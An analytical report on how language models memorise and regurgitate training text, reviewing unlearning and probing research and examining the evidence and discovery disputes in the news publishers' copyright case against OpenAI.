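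*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of what a model loses when memorised text is removed. The researchers measured how much a model's average prediction error over a large sample of text changes when its weights move slightly in different directions. The error rises sharply when the weights move in a direction that many texts rely on, but barely changes when only a few texts rely on it. The researchers expected to find memorised passages in the directions that few texts rely on, and removed such directions from three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B.

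| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit damaged specific abilities. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still recall most common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy in naming the heads of companies fell by 78 per cent. A developer who used this method to reduce regurgitation could end up with a model that invents more answers. An auditor should test for both regurgitation and invented answers after any such edit.

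The passages were not entirely gone either. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim full removal, and they expect some memorised text to return if someone trains the model further. Removal is difficult, according to Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, because the model's general command of language plays an important part in reciting a passage. They trained Pythia models on extra passages and found that methods for removing those passages often left them recoverable and made the model worse at other things.

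Some evidence points the other way. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) introduced BalancedSubnet, which searches for weights it can switch off to suppress a list of memorised passages without harming predictions on other text, and reported that performance on unrelated tasks held up well. But when Merullo and colleagues tried it on OLMo 2 7B, the model still recited 60 per cent of the historical quotations, which had not been on the list.

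*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that removing natural, typical passages did more damage than removing the artificial sequences that researchers often plant for these tests. A developer's success in removing planted sequences is therefore weak evidence that it could remove a novel. Switching off the neurons tied to one sequence often changes what the model recalls of others as well, according to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025).

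### False statements learned in post-training

A model can also memorise things it made up. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines reinforcement learning, a stage of training that follows next-token prediction. The model writes several attempts at a question, called *rollouts*, each with its reasoning and a final answer. A program scores only the final answers and adjusts the weights to make the successful rollouts more likely. If a rollout states in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona but still reaches the right answer, the training reinforces the false statement too.

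Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on questions about stories and trivia, saving a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, at eight stages. They collected false statements from successful rollouts and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three other false options. The memorisation score for each statement was

$$m = \text{average recall at later checkpoints} - \text{recall just before the update}$$

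where recall means picking the statement the model had made up. The score averaged 4.83 percentage points. For false statements from questions that the researchers had kept out of the training, it averaged 0.17. Statements that the model had taken back later in its reasoning stuck just as well as the others. When "none of the above" was one of the options, the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it.

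The comparison with questions kept out of training is convincing evidence that rewarding the rollouts caused the change. It is less clear how much this matters to users. The rise of about five points is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal accept that a model that picks a false statement from a list will not necessarily produce it unprompted. However, they found that the models became much more likely to write the statements after the update, which suggests the effect extends beyond multiple-choice tests.

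Nobody could have found this from the finished weights. An auditor might notice that a model favours some false statement, but the model could have picked it up from a website or be making it up. Searching the original training text would not help, because the model wrote the statement itself during later training. The rollouts show what the model wrote and which attempts the program rewarded, and the checkpoints show when the preference appeared. Atmakuru and Goyal had both because they ran the training themselves. A company's weights, even downloadable ones, include neither. Casper and colleagues call access to such records *outside-the-box access*. An auditor tracing a persistent false answer should ask for the post-training records as well as the original data.

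The result also blurs the line between memorised and invented output, since a model can first invent a statement and then learn it.

### Why auditors still have to prompt the model

Every detector described here was trained on checked answers. Armstrong and colleagues needed 50 questions, and Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled responses for their main probes. Without checked answers, an auditor cannot tell whether a detector's score reflects truth, confidence, or how well known the subject is.

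The detector may also fail when the type of question changes. Armstrong and colleagues found that in two of three small models, the direction for science questions was nearly at right angles to the direction for questions about common misconceptions, and a direction learned on one was little use for the other. The detector that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers did carry over to medicine and mathematics, possibly because its training covered many more subjects. Probes trained only on short trivia answers, however, scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A probe's settings are also specific to one network's internal values, so an auditor has to refit them for a different model and recheck them after an update.

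A sensible audit would therefore start with ordinary prompts and check a sample of the answers against an outside record. The auditor would train the probe on part of that sample, test it on a subject it has not seen, and score errors about famous people separately. The probe can then rank thousands more answers with a single pass each, instead of the ten repeats that semantic entropy needs. The case for studying internal activity is weaker for memorisation, because an auditor with the weights and the original text can already calculate the probability of any passage, which measures the risk of extraction more directly than any known feature.

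### What remains unexplained

Anthropic's method can show that one feature suppresses another, but not how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. This is a serious gap because recognising a name and reciting a passage both depend on that selection. It is also unclear why a half-familiar name switches off the refusal in one question but not in another. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* found that attention heads behave unusually on memorised passages, but did not show that this behaviour causes the recitation. Most of the experiments used models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, so the details may differ in the largest commercial models.

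None of these methods can list the texts a model has memorised. The edit that Merullo and colleagues devised suppresses memorised passages without anyone having to identify them first, but it does not reveal them, and the researchers could measure its effect only on passages they already had.

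## A worked case: the news publishers' tests of OpenAI's models

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and of reproducing some of those articles in its answers. The *Daily News* and seven sister papers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the Intercept have brought similar claims, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling the cases together. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

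Few auditors get more than one kind of access to a commercial model. In this case, experts have examined OpenAI's training data, searched records of ordinary conversations and prompted versions of GPT that the public cannot use. Some of their figures for the company's models differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

### The inspection room

In February 2024 the *Times* asked OpenAI for documents showing how it had used the newspaper's articles in training. Much of what is public about the search that followed comes from a July 2026 motion in which the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) ask the judge to punish OpenAI for its conduct. The motion gives only their side, and parts of the evidence are blacked out.

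At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said that the company had no tools for searching its training data efficiently and a search would take either side a very long time. They proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops on which the publishers' experts could look through the data. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, agreed.

The News Plaintiffs said they were interrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week. OpenAI declined to install some of the software they had asked for and shut down searches that were already running. In November 2024 its engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The two sides then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

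OpenAI, the company under investigation, controlled the machines. An auditor in the same position should insist on backups held by someone other than the host, and on a written list of software the host must install before work begins.

The publishers' experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the case to train its models, according to OpenAI's summary of their reports. PPC Land adds that OpenAI sees no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million or so.

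### Twenty million conversations

To find out what users had received, the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over all 20 million. In its objection of 24 November, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had themselves admitted that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. The News Plaintiffs (2025) had already told Judge Wang that user privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

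OpenAI's percentage is less decisive than it sounds, because the remaining 0.01 per cent of the 20 million conversations could be as many as 2,000. A search for rare events needs a large sample. If regurgitation occurs about once in a million conversations, a sample of one million has a 37 per cent chance of containing no cases.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample and refused to reconsider. OpenAI had already removed identifying details from all 20 million conversations, and she reasoned that OpenAI had either changed its mind about producing them or never meant to, neither of which, she wrote, "bode well for OpenAI". OpenAI (2025) objected again in December. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He found that users had a weaker privacy interest than the targets of a wiretap, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI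 voluntarily.

By then OpenAI had produced the logs, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in them. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs, which would mean an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. The News Plaintiffs quote her as saying that OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that this version still hid many of their names and web domains.

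The publishers also complain about what the sample left out. OpenAI had deleted over a million of the selected conversations before it could produce them, and it lost another 731,402 to what it called a processing error. It replaced them with other conversations, which the publishers say make up 10 per cent of the sample, though their two figures add up to nearer 9 per cent. The sample also covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT. According to the publishers, OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs, so nobody can now check how often API customers received newspaper text.

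### Project Giraffe

The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI could have searched its data all along. In March 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had no tool for finding the publishers' "intellectual property" in its logs. That May, Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company, declared under oath that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly.

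Judge Wang later ordered Monaco to testify again, after finding that OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed his first deposition and that he had come unprepared. His second deposition took place in April 2026, after the deadline for evidence. The News Plaintiffs say it revealed that OpenAI had been studying regurgitation since May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The staff had built tools to find the publishers' articles in the training data, to strip personal details from conversations, and to run tests on the results. By June 2023 they had a searchable set of 78 million conversations with the personal details removed, and later another of 10 million. They had also sorted *Times* articles by how likely a model was to regurgitate them. This work would have given the publishers' experts a far better starting point than unsorted data.

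OpenAI told the court in February 2026 that the Giraffe tests addressed a question closely related to the publishers' but not the same, and that the 78 million conversations were incomplete and unrepresentative. In May it said that the conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. In its formal reply to the July motion, reported in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the evidence process. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI described its conduct as routine in heavily litigated cases.

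OpenAI may be right that a tool that tests a prepared set of conversations can't search every stored log for millions of articles. But that doesn't explain why, on the publishers' account, OpenAI let the parties spend eight months negotiating a new sample without telling them it had a searchable one. If the 78 million conversations were on the inspection machine throughout, OpenAI's privacy objection to producing them is also hard to understand. Much of Monaco's testimony is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the tools could do.

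In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, all from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off deciding whether to impose sanctions. The July motion renewed the request for sanctions. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes the *Daily News*'s lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". No ruling on the motion appears to have been published by early December.

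### What the experts found

All the figures below come from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its request of 4 September for judgment without a trial. They include results from the publishers' experts, which OpenAI selected and summarised.

| Who ran the test | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim cases |
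| The publishers' experts | ChatGPT conversations | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011%, depending on the publisher |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen works | No cases |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 randomly chosen works | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* papers and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, using non-public models and special API configurations | Partial text from under 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

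Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations is 0.00012 per cent, or 1,200 per billion. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models, so one conversation each would produce about 1,200 cases at this rate. With so few cases in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 770 and 1,800 per billion, if the sample were random.

The publishers' experts reported similar or lower rates: 0.00011 per cent for the *Times* and the *Daily News* papers together, 0.00002 per cent for Ziff Davis, 0.000008 per cent for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002 per cent for the Intercept. The highest rate equals 22 cases in 20 million. The Intercept's rate would be less than half a case in 20 million, so its expert must have used a different denominator, perhaps a larger set of logs. These rates are lower partly because each covers only some of the publishers' articles.

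The replaced conversations alone are unlikely to change the result much. Suppose that OpenAI replaced two million logs, that the missing ones contained regurgitation ten times as often as the rest, and that the replacements contained none. The original sample would then have contained about 51 cases instead of 24.

The redactions may have hidden some verbatim copying, because searches for it depend on unbroken runs of words and news articles are full of the names that privacy tools remove. One redacted name in the middle of a 60-word passage would split it into two fragments of about 30 words. OpenAI says that the longest verbatim passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words, and redactions may have shortened both. A count of verbatim passages also omits copies with small changes. The sample probably mixes conversations from before and after OpenAI added its filter, so a single rate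 does not describe either version of the product.

**The 68,000 outputs.** Finding no cases here sounds like stronger evidence than finding 24 in the conversations, but the sample is much smaller. If $n$ independent outputs contain no cases, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{68{,}000} \approx 0.0044\%$$

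This is about 37 times the rate found in the conversations. If the prompts had produced regurgitation at the conversations' rate, the expert would still have had about a 92 per cent chance of finding none. At a uniform rate of one case per 830,000 outputs, a tester would need about 2.5 million outputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case.

The outputs were not independent either. The expert collected about 96 for each of the 710 works, but if the model has not memorised an article, asking about it 96 times reveals little more than asking once. In the extreme case where all the outputs about a work succeed or fail together, the study amounts to 710 trials and rules out only rates above about 0.42 per cent of works. In an archive of 10.8 million works, these prompts could then still bring out some 45,000.

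**The adversarial prompts.** An average of 2.3 per cent across 19 articles shows little about how much of any one article was reproduced. The expert would have got the same average if the model had reproduced 44 per cent of one article and none of the other 18. Nineteen articles are also too few to reliably find heavily memorised ones if they are uncommon. If one article in a hundred were memorised in full, a random sample of 19 would include none of them 83 per cent of the time.

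Random selection fairly represents the whole archive, but the archive includes sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Two-thirds of the *Times* works date from before 1981. A publisher worried about regurgitation should separately test the articles that many websites have copied.

**The 250 million prompts.** "Under 2.6 per cent" can still mean a great many articles. The *Times* alone asserts 6,030,928, according to PPC Land. If OpenAI calculated the share over all the works of the publishers whose experts ran these tests, just under 2.6 per cent would mean partial text from more than 150,000 articles. The share would be higher if the calculation counted only articles in the training data. The publishers' experts say that 58 per cent of the works in the whole case were in that data. At that rate, 2.6 per cent of all works would be about 4.5 per cent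 of those used in training.

Most of the extracted passages may have been short. The average of 4.4 per cent would be about 35 words of an 800-word article, slightly less than the fifty tokens that researchers usually require as evidence. A similar share of a long work is much more text, such as the 3,200 words of *Harry Potter* that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from GPT-4.1. To judge how serious the results are, a court would need to know how many works yielded more than fifty consecutive words and how many yielded most of their text.

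The 4.4 per cent is not directly comparable with the 2.3 per cent from OpenAI's expert, because it leaves out every work that yielded nothing. Counting all the works, and assuming that they are of similar length, the publishers' experts extracted at most

$$0.026 \times 0.044 = 0.0011$$

or about 0.11 per cent of the text. OpenAI's expert therefore obtained roughly twenty times as much per work. He used about 500 prompts for each, whereas 250 million prompts spread over several million works would be a few dozen each at most. The experts may also have counted different lengths of match. Either way, the larger study was broader but probably less intensive, so its low percentages do not establish how much a determined user could extract from a particular article.

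### Why the figures are compatible

Regurgitation in ordinary use requires a user who asks for something the model has memorised, intentionally or not, and a system that then produces it. The rate in the conversation logs combines the two:

$$\text{rate in use} = P(\text{a prompt that could bring out the text}) \times P(\text{output} \mid \text{such a prompt})$$

If one conversation in 100,000 contained such a prompt, and ChatGPT produced the text 12 per cent of the time, the rate would be 0.00012 per cent, the same as in the logs. The expert's adversarial tests use such a prompt every time, so they measure only the second probability. Their result can therefore be thousands of times higher than the rate in the logs, even if both measurements are correct.

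The filter also belongs in the second probability. The publishers' experts used non-public models and special API settings, and OpenAI argues that their results should be discounted because no ordinary user could do the same. This objection is fair if the results are used to estimate what readers receive, but weak if they are used to show what the weights encode, which filters and refusals do not change.

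The prompts matter just as much. The complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that closely matched *Times* articles. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). It also wanted to question the consultant who had worked on it. The request was reasonable, since the exhibit alone cannot show how much text the prompts supplied or how many attempts failed.

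MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports a similar figure from a parallel case brought by authors. OpenAI says that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversations regurgitated text from the plaintiffs' books, usually a few dozen words. This agrees with the figures from the news case, but it has the same limits as evidence about what the weights contain.

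### Which figure matters in law

Courts assess fair use by four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argues that people don't use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles, and that it trains its models to refuse such requests. Its economic expert found no effect on visits to the publishers' websites. OpenAI also relies on the 2015 appeal ruling in favour of Google Books, which held that some lost sales are not enough and that the harm must be "meaningful or significant". It adds that the plaintiffs' experts in the Google case extracted 16 per cent of a book from Google's service, compared with an average of under 4.4 per cent in this case.

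That last comparison is weak, because a 4.4 per cent average does not show the largest share anyone extracted from a single article. The general argument about markets is stronger. The *Times* is unlikely to lose a subscriber over an article that can be extracted only with hundreds of adversarial prompts. The conversation logs are better evidence of whether readers use ChatGPT as a substitute.

The law professor Sag (2026) takes a similar view of the evidence in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, arguing that courts should look at a model's outputs "under realistic conditions" to judge how far a use transforms the original. He considers copying for technical purposes fair if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience and causes no significant market harm. Sag filed in support of neither party, although OpenAI has since quoted his brief as one of twenty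 backing its position. Under his test, the 24 cases would probably count for much more than any output the publishers' experts forced the models to produce.

The phrase is still open to dispute. Trying to read an article without paying for it is realistic behaviour, even if few people do it through ChatGPT. Conversations from before the filter also show what real users received, so the 88 million logs that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce could be better evidence than a sample that mixes the two periods.

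A different legal question is whether the model itself is a copy of the works it has memorised. If it is, according to Lemley and Cooper, creating the model infringes copyright, subject to any fair-use defence, and so does copying its weights to another computer. This would be true even if no user ever received any of the text, so the number of times the model reproduced the works in ordinary conversations would not affect whether a copy exists, though it could still matter for fair use.

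In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a music rights organisation, the Munich Regional Court accepted a claim of this kind on 11 November 2025. It found that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs, and that the outputs also infringed. The same year, however, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two cases involved different laws, models and kinds of work, so neither ruling is a basis for predicting what an American judge will decide. American courts have rejected the broader claim that a model infringes simply because it was trained on a work, but as of mid-2026 none had decided whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it.

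Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to treat a model as containing a copy only if it is "straightforward" to extract the work. They think this is the most likely reading of current law but find it unsatisfying as policy. The US Copyright Office has taken the stricter position that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case in support. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, but says he had no clients as of July 2026.

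A court applying the "straightforward" test would learn little from either side's averages. It would have to look at individual works and ask how many attempts each took, how much of the original the prompt supplied, and how much the model reproduced. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would probably pass, since a few opening characters were enough to recover the whole book. An article that yielded 35 words after repeated prompting probably would not. The newspaper articles that GPT-4 reproduced over several paragraphs fall between these cases, and whether they pass could depend on the missing prompts.

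A particular answer could infringe copyright whatever the court decides about training. OpenAI accepts that this would need a separate analysis of the answer and the original. A single one of the 24 cases could matter in that analysis, even though it is one in nearly a million conversations. But a few dozen words may not be enough to infringe, especially if the original is factual reporting.

The publishers call ChatGPT's use of articles freshly fetched by web search "grounding" and complain about it separately from training. OpenAI says its system extracts facts from the fetched pages, and that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. The 78 million conversations contain no searches of this kind, so they can help measure regurgitation from the weights, but not how often ChatGPT copied a page it had just found.

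### The case in December 2026

On 4 September, the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked for judgment without a full trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) described the stakes as the AI industry's business models and publishers' control over their work. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the publishers' motion concerns only training. In its response of 23 October, OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 cases and disputed who owns millions of the articles and whether they are properly registered. The publishers filed their opposition the same day, arguing that the companies want to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

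*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government supports OpenAI's position that training is fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither party, agrees that the training was probably fair use but thinks that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. OpenAI's chronology of the case lists two orders that narrowed the publishers' claims. Judge Stein had not ruled on the September motions by early November, and they still appeared to be pending in early December.

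The unresolved request for sanctions could affect what evidence a jury sees. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose, and to find that the logs contained, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. If they succeed, OpenAI will not be able to cite its figure of 24 cases or argue from the logs that regurgitation was rare. Both sides could still use the publishers' forced-extraction results.
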